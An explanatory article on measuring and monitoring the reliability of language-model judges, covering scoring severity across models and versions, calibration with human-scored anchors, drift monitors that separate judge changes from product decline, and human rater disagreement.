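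A second tool, generalizability theory, splits the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) by source. If several judges score every essay more than once, it can separate the variance due to differences between essays, differences in the judges' severity, disagreements about particular essays, and repeat calls that give different scores. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies it to human and model raters of a Chinese language exam.

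### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli applied both tools to twelve judges in August 2026. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice answers for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the ENEM, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The 1,400 English essays came from a 2012 competition on automated scoring, and two trained raters had marked each one. Every judge scored every essay in its set three times and returned only the scores, without first writing an explanation. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

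Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data and reported the predictions that failed. But the preregistration is weaker than one in a public registry, because Sunkavalli worked alone and kept the dated plan in a repository the author controlled.

The table shows each judge's average difference from the human scores on the Portuguese essays and its correlation with those scores. A negative difference means the judge was harsher than the human raters.

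| Judge | Average distance (of 1,000 points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
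| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The judges' correlations with the human ranking are all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severities differ by up to 219 points. The largest gap is between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which match the human ranking about equally well. Sonnet scores the same essay lower by an average of 44 points per competency, more than a full 40-point step on the rubric. A team that chose its judge by correlation alone would not know how severe that judge was.

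The human scores are an unreliable baseline. They come from online platforms that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no information about who gave it. If those markers were generous, every judge would look harsher than it is. Generous marking can't affect the 219-point difference between judges. It also can't fully explain the negative values, because all eleven judges that scored the English essays were harsher than the trained raters on every set.

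On the English sets, the harshest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% of the score range apart, while the two human raters' averages differed by about 1%. After allowing for the larger number of judges, Sunkavalli estimates that severity varies 8 to 15 times as much among judges as among trained raters. But this ratio depends heavily on which human raters are used for comparison. In the Council of Europe example, the harshest and most lenient of the 18 raters were 1.23 levels apart on a scale spanning three levels. That is 41% of the range, a wider spread than the judges had on any of the English sets.

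Severity also depends on the rubric and the essays. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56). In an exploratory test, asking for one overall score instead of five moved a judge's severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge in Portuguese but near the middle in English, where Haiku 4.5 was harshest. A correction worked out on one exam therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

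The variance of the Portuguese scores breaks down as follows.

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the judges | 16.7% |
| Disagreements about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Repeat calls | 7.8% |

Correcting each judge's average would remove the 16.7%, and averaging many repeat calls would remove the 7.8%, but neither would reduce the 15.3%. The 60.2% includes any error that all twelve judges share, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If they all undervalue humour, for example, the lower scores they give humorous essays count as a difference between essays.

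The results gave little support to two of the other predictions. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people, as measured by quadratically weighted kappa (QWK). Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029, and chance alone could produce one of 0.107. The test would have missed any swap smaller than 0.107, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

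Whether the judges showed more halo than human raters depended on the comparison. In the preregistered one, the judges' marks for Portuguese competencies showed somewhat more halo than human marks for English traits. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same English traits as the two human raters, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher halo. Sunkavalli treats the question as open. Scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median halo of the six cheapest judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

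### Five version changes and a withdrawn judge

Sunkavalli predicted that a new version of a judge would change its severity while its agreement with people, measured by QWK, stayed the same. Most teams would have trouble noticing such a change because they monitor only agreement. All five version changes did change severity by more than chance would explain, but none kept QWK within the 0.02 margin Sunkavalli had set, and four clearly changed it.

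| Version change | Change in average score | Change in QWK (90% interval) | Correlation, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50, 0.53 |

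The failed prediction is less reassuring than it sounds. A large change in severity usually changes QWK but not correlation, and the last column shows that correlation hardly changed. It even rose slightly for Sonnet 4.6, whose average fell by 133 points. For a team monitoring correlation, the drift would have been almost as hard to detect as Sunkavalli predicted.

All the judges ran on Amazon Bedrock, which may have changed how it runs a model at the same time as the model itself changed. Zhang and Yang avoided this problem by using fixed copies of open-weight models, and also found shifts in both directions. The newest judges in the audit, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, date from February 2026, so the audit provides little evidence about how severely current models grade.

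Between the Portuguese and English rounds, the provider classified Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access for accounts like Sunkavalli's. Sunkavalli found this out when all twelve requests to score the anchor set failed. The anchor set was twelve fixed essays that every judge was due to score at three points in the study. Sunkavalli had designed this check to catch a less obvious problem, a judge that keeps returning scores but scores differently, and no such case came up. A team can't count on running an old judge again for comparison, so it should score its anchor set and keep the results while the judge is still available.

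### Mapping a judge's scores onto the human scale

Sunkavalli then tested several remedies on the Portuguese essays. These tests are exploratory, since they were not preregistered and came after the main results. Each test used up to 100 human-scored essays as anchors to work out a correction, then applied it to 400 others.

The simplest correction is a mean offset. If the judge's scores for the anchors average 148 points below the human scores, the team adds 148 to every judge score. A linear mapping multiplies each score by a constant and adds a second constant, so it can also stretch or compress the scale. Equipercentile mapping matches percentile ranks, so a judge score at the 90th percentile becomes the human score at the 90th percentile.

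The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square error), averaged over the judges. The last two columns are for Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600. A false fail is an essay that passes under the human score but fails under the judge's, and a false pass is the reverse. Both columns give shares of all essays.

| Correction | Typical error | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
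| Mean offset | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

An error of 191 points is worse than the error from giving every essay the average human score. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so that method would have a typical error of about 180. Before correction, seven of the twelve judges had larger errors than that.

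Correcting the mean offset takes few anchors and accounts for most of the improvement. The error falls to 167 points with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More anchors wouldn't help much, because the remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile mapping to overfitting, but a simpler explanation is that the mapping gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores. Any method that does this has a typical error of about σ√(2(1 − *r*)), where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and *r* is their correlation with the judge's scores. With σ at 180 and *r* at 0.515, the average for the twelve judges, this error is 177 points, so the mapping would do badly even with unlimited anchors.

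The same arithmetic suggests that the linear mapping is an ordinary regression line. Sunkavalli calls it linear equating, but in testing that usually means matching the mean and the spread, which would also give an error of about 177. A regression line gives σ√(1 − *r*²), or 154 points, which is the reported figure. Regression reduces the average error by pulling scores towards the middle, so the corrected scores have only about half the spread of the human ones. This makes it a poor way to award top grades, because hardly any essay would reach them.

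#### At the pass mark

Correcting Nova Lite's average prevents most of its false fails but also causes some weak essays to pass. Overall, 26% of the essays still get the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that even after calibration, none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions without human help.

Equipercentile mapping gets slightly more essays wrong (28%), but it produces as many false passes as false fails, so the overall pass rate is right. With the mean offset, the pass rate would be six points too high. A school that reports pass rates might therefore choose a different mapping from one that wants the most accurate score for each student. A school that worries most about failing good students might accept the mean offset's extra false passes.

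A check on one English essay set used the second human rater as the standard. The judges' uncorrected scores wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays, depending on the judge, with a median of 66%. The first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

A single offset also assumes that the judge is equally severe on all essays. On the Portuguese set, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this is an artefact, because an essay is more likely to land in the top fifth if its human marker was generous. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English sets by sorting essays by one rater's score and comparing the judges with the other rater. Only two of the four sets showed the pattern.

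#### After a version change

Separate offsets for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 would remove the false 133-point fall from a school's records. In Sunkavalli's simulation with 100 anchors, the remaining error in the trend was within 13 points 95% of the time. (Correcting an average is easier than correcting individual scores, because disagreements about particular essays largely cancel out.)

Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than measuring it. Sunkavalli compared the two versions' scores for the same 20 essays, averaging three calls per score. This comparison detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The 19-point change in Opus needed about 100 essays. Small samples are enough because both versions score the same essays, so differences in essay quality cancel out.

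This check needs no human scores, only the old judge's scores for the same essays. With 20 essays, its estimate of the size of the shift has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 50 points either way, so a team can use it to detect a shift and then recalibrate on a larger set with human scores. Monitoring QWK on 20 essays detected the large Sonnet change 77% of the time, but it requires human scores and doesn't show the direction of the shift.

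### Consistency without accuracy

A common response to an unreliable judge is to run it several times and average the scores. Sunkavalli measures what this buys with a statistic called dependability:

φ(*k*) = *E* / (*E* + *R*/*k*).

Here *E* is the variance between essays, *R* is the variance between repeat calls and *k* is the number of calls. With the average values for the twelve judges (*E* = 13,716 and *R* = 1,877), dependability is 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for three. Nine of the judges reached the usual target of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two.

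The formula contains no human score, so a judge can be almost perfectly dependable and still score essays 189 points too low. Sonnet 4.6 came close to this, with a typical error of 243 points with three calls. If its repeat calls vary as much as the average judge's, removing all the remaining noise would reduce this error by only about one point. Depending on the judge, between 38% and 100% of the noise was also avoidable, because it came from the randomness setting that Sunkavalli had chosen.

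Sunkavalli had predicted that the best judges would match the accuracy of a second human rater. They did so on one of the four sets of English essays, where Qwen3-32B had a typical error of 2.63 points and the human raters differed by 2.74. On another set, the best judge's error was 3.54 points, while the human raters differed by 1.88.

Two other audits from 2026 found the same gap between consistency and accuracy in different tasks. Norman and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders, with the randomness setting at zero. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges tested for it, yet one position won about 69% of the time when it should have won half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and one position won about 62% of the time. Because a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect reliability score, Norman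 and colleagues recommend measuring position bias before calling any judge reliable.

They also found that a judge's accuracy on one kind of task poorly predicts its accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels mark objectively correct answers. They turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so some of those models might do better in normal use.

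Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, checked consistency first and compared a judge with people only afterwards. Seven judges scored summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and generated images: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models (vision versions for the images), and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. Each judge worked with four near-identical prompts, namely the original and versions with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The researchers then fitted a relative of the Rasch model:

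P(score ≥ *k*) = σ(α(θ − βₖ)).

In this model, θ is the quality of the answer, βₖ is the threshold for a score of *k*, α is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality, and σ is the logistic function. The thresholds and α can differ from prompt to prompt, but θ must stay the same. If small changes in wording make the scores reflect quality much more or less closely, the judge fails the first check. The second check is how precisely we can estimate θ from the scores.

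No judge passed both checks on every criterion. The image results are the clearest case of reliability without validity. The judges' scores estimated θ precisely, with a reliability of 0.80 to 0.96, but their correlation with human ratings was close to zero. Choi and colleagues conclude that the judges were measuring something other than what the human raters had in mind, and that no rescaling would fix this.

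Choi and colleagues' method is less suited to measuring severity. It centres each judge's quality estimates near zero and fits the thresholds separately, so uniform harshness mostly raises a judge's thresholds and barely changes its quality estimates. Comparing those estimates with human ones, as they do, could therefore miss a gap like the 219 points between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6.

They suggest that rescaling may partly close the gap for text, where the correlations with human ratings were 0.2 to 0.5. The gain would be small. Even the best straight-line mapping leaves 87% of the error from giving every answer the average human score when the correlation is 0.5, and 98% when it is 0.2.

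## Telling a changed judge from a changed product in a live stream

When the average score on a company's dashboard falls, the chatbot's answers may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. Unlike a researcher who replaces the judge in an experiment, a team watching a live stream often has only the scores and doesn't know whether or when the judge changed.

### Retired judges and quiet updates

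Little public evidence shows how changing the judge affects a running system. One documented case is FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that checks whether answers stick to a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the maintainers updated the judge models a year later and kept the same test prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 85.3% on what appears to be the first version, according to the LLM Stats page *FACTS Grounding*, and 69.9% on the second. Anyone who overlooked the version number would think the model had become much less accurate.

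The 15 points don't measure the effect of the judges alone, because the maintainers may also have generated new answers. A clean comparison would have both sets of judges score the same stored answers.

Other benchmarks have lost their judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the November 2023 GPT-4 Preview, which judged the AlpacaEval leaderboard. AlpacaEval scores published since then must come from earlier runs, another host or a different judge, and a different judge would make them hard to compare with the old ones. The original version of LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a set of 500 difficult user queries, relies on GPT-4 Turbo, which *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues) also used as a judge. The problem is common because most benchmarks are hardcoded to use a particular closed model, according to *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026).

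OpenAI plans to shut down more judges: GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Several of the length experiments used GPT-4o Mini, so researchers won't be able to repeat them through the standard API after the January shutdown. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the January group, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models. It can retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice.

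A model's retirement has a date, so a team can run the audit that Zhang and Yang propose before it switches. But a provider can also change a model without changing its name. In 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind the API name chatgpt-4o-latest, so any team using that name for its judge got a new judge without changing its code. Willison (2025) complained that the release notes consisted of a single tweet.

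A team that logs the model name, prompt version and parser failures with every score, as part of the audit trail that Yang and colleagues recommend, can quickly check whether its own edits caused a drop in scores. It can't use the log to detect an unannounced change by the provider.

### How Li's monitor works

Li designed a monitor for this situation in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. A cheap judge scores every live item.
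2. A strong judge scores a random sample of the items, 30% in the main set-up. Its scores correct the errors of the cheap judge.
3. One evidence process uses these scores to look for a drop in quality, separately for each topic and criterion.
4. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 anchors with human labels. After every fifth live item, the current strong judge rescores one anchor chosen at random.
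5. A second evidence process checks whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed since the start.

The anchors are old answers, so changes to the chatbot cannot affect their scores. But a change in the strong judge affects both processes. The monitor combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts, using a guard window of a fixed number of items.

| Alarms | Verdict |
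|---|---|
| Neither process raises an alarm | None |
| The anchor alarm comes first, or follows the quality alarm within the guard window | Judge |
| The quality alarm comes first, and no anchor alarm follows within the guard window | System |

The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge can set off the quality alarm before the anchors have provided enough evidence of the change. With a window of 300 items, the team waits for 300 more items after a quality alarm before attributing it to the product.

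The monitor uses a strong judge because the cheap one is unreliable on some qualities. In Li's tests, the scores that the cheap judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and the strong judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave chatbot answers correlated at 0.81 on helpfulness but only 0.23 on verbosity. Checking each topic separately also matters. When Li simulated a mild decline in the helpfulness of creative writing only, a version of the monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of items.

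### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A rolling z-test is a simpler way to watch the anchors. It compares the average gap over the latest anchors with the original average and raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single test, and with 20 independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Consecutive windows share most of their anchors, so the risk grows more slowly than this, but it keeps growing as long as the team keeps testing.

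Li's evidence processes instead work like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has changed. Let *g* be the judge's score minus the human label for an anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let *q* be the average of *g* before monitoring began. A bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the gambler's money by

*e* = 1 + λ(*q* − *g*).

The stake λ depends only on earlier anchors. A bet that the judge has become more lenient uses *g* − *q* instead. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* equals *q* on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair game ever multiplies the starting money by *c* is at most 1/*c*. Because this limit covers the whole game, the team can check the money after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

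With five criteria and two directions, there are ten bets. If the team accepts a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, each bet can have a 0.5% chance, so the alarm threshold is 200.

Suppose the judge's scores fall by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lowers the rescaled gap *g* by 0.06. With *q* at 0.5 and a stake of 2, each anchor multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 2 × 0.06, or 1.12. The gambler has 1.12⁴⁶ ≈ 184 units after 46 anchors and 206 after 47, which sets off the alarm. With one anchor for every five live items, the alarm goes off after 235 live items.

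Real anchors are noisier. At this example's maximum stake of 2, a single anchor that the judge scored a full point above its label would wipe out the gambler's money. The stakes therefore have to be smaller and based on earlier anchors. Li accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 100, or 41 anchors in the idealised case. But when a stricter prompt lowered the judge's correctness scores by 0.12 and its helpfulness scores by 0.15, the median alarm came after 370 items instead of the idealised 205.

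### Results for two judge changes

The judge scores and human ratings in Li's experiments are real. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,498 chatbot answers from the dataset HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from a second dataset, TL;DR. Li then made two changes to the judge:

- **A different model:** Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was slightly more lenient, raising the average on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria by 0.02 to 0.07.
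- **A stricter prompt:** Gemini 3.1 Pro had to keep the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered four of the five averages by 0.04 to 0.15.

Each simulated stream has 1,200 items with stored scores, and any change comes at item 300. Li simulated the product's decline by drawing later items in one topic from a pool that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge high. The model change that Li calls a silent version bump is a swap between two separately named models, not a recorded case of a provider changing a judge without notice.

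The table shows the results with 200 anchors, one rescored after every fifth item. Delays are medians, counted from the change.

| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Change of model detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, guard window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| The same, guard window of 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
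| The same, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Delay | 370 items | 205 items |
| Product decline attributed to the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False alarms with no change | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The monitor never attributed the change of judge model to the product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the quality process detects only falling scores. The new judge was more lenient, which raises scores, so the change was very unlikely to set off a quality alarm. Two of the 60 HelpSteer2 detections also seem to have been false alarms from before the change, because Li's comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 97%, or 58 of 60.

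The strict prompt is a better test because it lowers the scores, just as a worse product would. But in half of the 120 runs the product also got worse, and Li's rule still counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those runs. With the widest guard window, the monitor gave the correct verdict in 57 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which only the judge changed.

#### Comparison with older methods

The rolling z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. In the HelpSteer2 runs with a judge change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. It detected the change of model much faster than the betting process, with a median delay of 130 items against 498, but a team couldn't act on its alarms because it usually raises one even when nothing has changed.

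Li also tested the Page–Hinkley detector, a method from the 1950s that adds up deviations from the expected average and raises an alarm when the running total moves too far. Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams. On HelpSteer2, it then raised false alarms in only 8% of streams, but it detected the change of model in only 8% of runs and the strict prompt in 65%. On TL;DR, it detected 40% of model changes and every strict prompt. The betting process detected more of these changes on HelpSteer2 and at least as many on TL;DR, and it needed no unchanged streams to set its threshold. When Li artificially lowered the judge's HelpSteer2 scores by 0.25, Page–Hinkley detected every change and the betting process detected 97%, but Page–Hinkley had a median delay of 295 items, compared with 120 for the betting process.

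#### Enough anchors to win the race

When the judge becomes stricter, the verdict depends on whether evidence builds up faster for the quality alarm or the anchor alarm. In one test with the artificial drop of 0.25, Li rescored only one anchor, from a set of 50, for every 20 items. The quality alarm went off so far ahead of the anchor alarm that the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product on HelpSteer2, and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. A team with too few anchor checks could therefore be confident in the wrong verdict.

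Sampling more live items with the strong judge makes this mistake more likely, because the quality alarm goes off sooner. With the strict prompt, one anchor check per five items and a guard window of 50, the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the product rose from 7% when the strong judge scored a tenth of the items to 33% when it scored three tenths. A team that scores more items with the strong judge therefore also has to check anchors more often, or wait longer before deciding whether the judge or the product changed.

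Li recommends a large anchor set and frequent checks, but the model-change experiments varied set size and check frequency together. Frequency probably matters more for detection speed, because each check uses one anchor regardless of the set's size. With the set fixed at 200 anchors, going from one check per 20 items to one per five cut the median detection delay for the strict prompt from 830 items to 430. A larger set mainly helps the anchors represent the range of live answers.

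#### What it costs

The main set-up costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. Of that 0.64, the cheap judge contributes 0.125, the sample of live items about 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. The widest guard window, which produced the 110 correct verdicts, raises the total to between 0.68 and 0.71.

A cheaper set-up, which costs 0.21, normally sends only 2% of live items to the strong judge, sends more when evidence of a decline builds up, and rescores an anchor once every 20 items. This version missed 95% of the simulated product declines on HelpSteer2, so the saving isn't worth much. With 50 anchors rescored at that rate, the monitor detected only 7% of the model changes.

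At Li's prices, the strong judge costs $1.56 per thousand items, so the main set-up saves about 56 cents per thousand. A team that currently uses only the cheap judge would pay about five times as much. These figures leave out the human labels, which could easily cost more than the judge calls.

### When the verdict can mislead

A "system" verdict means that the scores fell and the anchors showed no change in the judge. It doesn't prove that the product got worse, because stream shift, such as the bank's harder questions in tax season, can also lower the scores without affecting the anchors. Checking each topic separately helps if only the mix of topics has changed, but not if the questions within a topic have become harder. To find out whether the product got worse, the team needs people to grade some recent answers.

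The anchors can also stop resembling live traffic. If the chatbot starts answering questions about a new product and the judge changes only in how it scores those answers, the old anchors won't reveal the change. A change limited to one topic is harder to detect even when the anchors cover that topic, because Li pools all topics in the anchor process to avoid splitting the evidence.

The anchor process also tracks only average scores. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 changed by less than 0.01, but 30% of the answers got a different score. If a judge became harsher on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma did in Zhang and Yang's experiment, the average gap could stay almost the same. A team that uses its judge to rank answers should therefore compare individual scores as well.

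#### Human labels that age

Li warns that the anchor labels may become outdated as people's standards change, and recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. When the bank's managers start to require a link to the form, the judge's anchor scores and the old labels both stay the same, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the team then updates the judge's prompt to match, the monitor may report judge drift even though the judge has improved. After relabelling, the team has to calculate a new starting gap, or the new labels will look like a change in the judge.

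A team can detect a change in the judge without human labels. Each anchor's label stays fixed, so it cancels out when the monitor compares the average gap now with the average gap at the start, leaving only the change in the judge's average score. The team could instead store the old judge's score for each anchor and compare the new score with it, as in Sunkavalli's 20-essay check. This would probably also detect changes sooner, since a judge's new scores usually agree more closely with its old scores than with human labels. The team would still need the labels to tell whether the new judge is better or worse.

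#### Changes at the same time

If the judge and the product change together, the monitor reports only "judge". Li reasons that the quality alarm can't be trusted once its reference has changed. After an anchor alarm, the monitor therefore can't report a product decline until the team sets a new baseline for the judge.

A team that stores its conversations can have the current judge score one sample from before the alarm and one from after it. Because the same judge scores both samples, a clear difference between their scores must come from the answers or the questions. This works even if the provider has retired the old judge.

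#### Long streams and noisy judges

Two features of the simulation probably make the monitor perform better than it would in a live system. First, every judge change came after only 60 anchor checks. Li's formula sets the stake using the average of past gaps. If that average covers the whole history, a change in a judge that has been stable for thousands of checks could barely move the average, so the stake would be too small and the process would detect the change late. Restarting the process every month would help, but each restart carries a risk of a false alarm, up to 10% with Li's settings.

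Second, the simulation used stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge may give a different score on a repeat call, so a starting average based on one call per anchor will be slightly wrong. Over a long stream, this error can cause the betting process to signal a change when the judge hasn't changed, and the guaranteed limit on false alarms no longer holds. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

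## What repeated human ratings show about a judge

The human label on an anchor is usually a single number, but it may summarize the ratings of several people who disagreed. In the chatbot conversations used in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn independently, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. A team that keeps the separate ratings can check whether its judge errs on answers that people agree about or only on answers they disagree about. Errors on answers that people agree about are faults in the judge, while the others may not be.

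### Why raters disagree

If one of the bank's graders gives a chatbot answer a 3 and another gives it an 8, what the team should do about the judge depends on why they disagree.

One grader may have made a slip, such as misreading the answer or clicking the wrong number. Disagreeing with that rating isn't an error by the judge. The team can ask the grader to look again, or collect more ratings, since random slips tend to cancel out across many ratings.

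The rubric may be ambiguous. If it requires a "complete" answer, one grader may look only for a reply to the customer's question, while the other also expects the next step. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of labelling "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". "Berlin" could be a location or an organisation, and the guidelines have to specify which. A judge also has to use one reading, and tuning it to the majority label would build in whichever reading most graders happened to choose. The team should settle the wording first and then collect new ratings.

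Sometimes the graders lack information. The correct fee for the chatbot to quote may depend on the customer's account type, which isn't in the transcript. Similarly, graders can't tell whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. The judge lacks this context too, so it needs either the missing information or the option to answer "can't tell".

Finally, the graders may value different things. If one cares most about courtesy and the other about speed, no single score is right for both. The team has to either decide whose standard the judge should follow or have the judge predict the spread of ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic part.

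Any of the four causes can produce the same 3 and 8. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make this point in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers. They list five causes of their own (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity) and argue that each may need a different change to the annotation process. Treating all disagreement as error would therefore be a mistake. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label Reddit comments for toxic implications, and found that apparent disagreements were often defensible alternative readings.

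#### One judge and two panels

A judge can look good or useless depending on which human raters it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The scores of the judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, but with the crowdworkers' average at only 0.03 to 0.07.

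Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, so they were little use for comparing systems. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The usual reliability check would not have revealed the problem, since both panels passed it (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd).

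Expertise may not explain the gap, because the experts saw one another's scores before rating a second time. Averaging all eight ratings would have produced a label that matched neither group's. *Whose Gold?* (2026) also measures judges against each pool of raters separately. It reports that the pools disagree greatly on individual items, and that this disagreement is not visible in small leaderboards.

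### Building a disagreement set

A disagreement set holds cases in which people differ from the judge or from one another, along with every rater's label. To build one, the bank could draw 1,000 conversations at random and have two graders and the judge score each. Suppose 100 are disputed. The bank might send all 100 to three more graders, together with 100 of the 900 agreed cases. The agreed cases show how the judge does on ordinary conversations, and they can reveal mistakes that the first two graders and the judge share. The bank also has to record how it sampled, since each agreed case in the set represents nine of the original conversations.

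The graders should work without seeing the judge's score or one another's. In SummEval, the experts' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 after they had seen their colleagues' scores. Some of that rise may come from corrected mistakes and some from deference, but we can't tell from the second-round scores how much came from each.

Each grader should write down a reason for their rating before the graders discuss it. If one writes "quotes the wrong fee" and another writes "polite and clear", this suggests that one of them missed a fact or didn't have the account record. Reasons like "too curt" and "quick and correct" suggest that the graders value different things.

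Adjudication then assigns a cause to each dispute and need not pick a winner. The graders can correct a slip, reword an unclear criterion or look up a missing record. Where the graders' values differ, both labels should stand. For the human reference set in *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled 506 cases independently and settled their conflicts by discussion. This suits their task, which was to judge whether a response satisfied a specific requirement. For a criterion such as tone, settling conflicts by discussion would erase the disagreement being studied.

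A team should keep the original ratings after adjudication, each with the grader's identity, the date and the version of the rubric. It needs the identities to tell a severe grader from a difficult answer, and the separate ratings to study disagreement. One public release of SummEval contains only averaged scores, so it couldn't be used for Narayanan's comparison.

### How pooling helps a judge

Suppose five people rate an answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it a 3. The pooled label is the median, also 3, so the judge's score matches it exactly. The table shows how each rater's score compares with the same label.

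| Rating | Distance from the median of all five | Distance from the median of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Four of the five people look wrong and the judge looks perfect, but a judge that always answered 3 without reading anything would have done just as well here. The score of 3 also doesn't show that people are deeply divided over this answer, which may be the most important thing about it.

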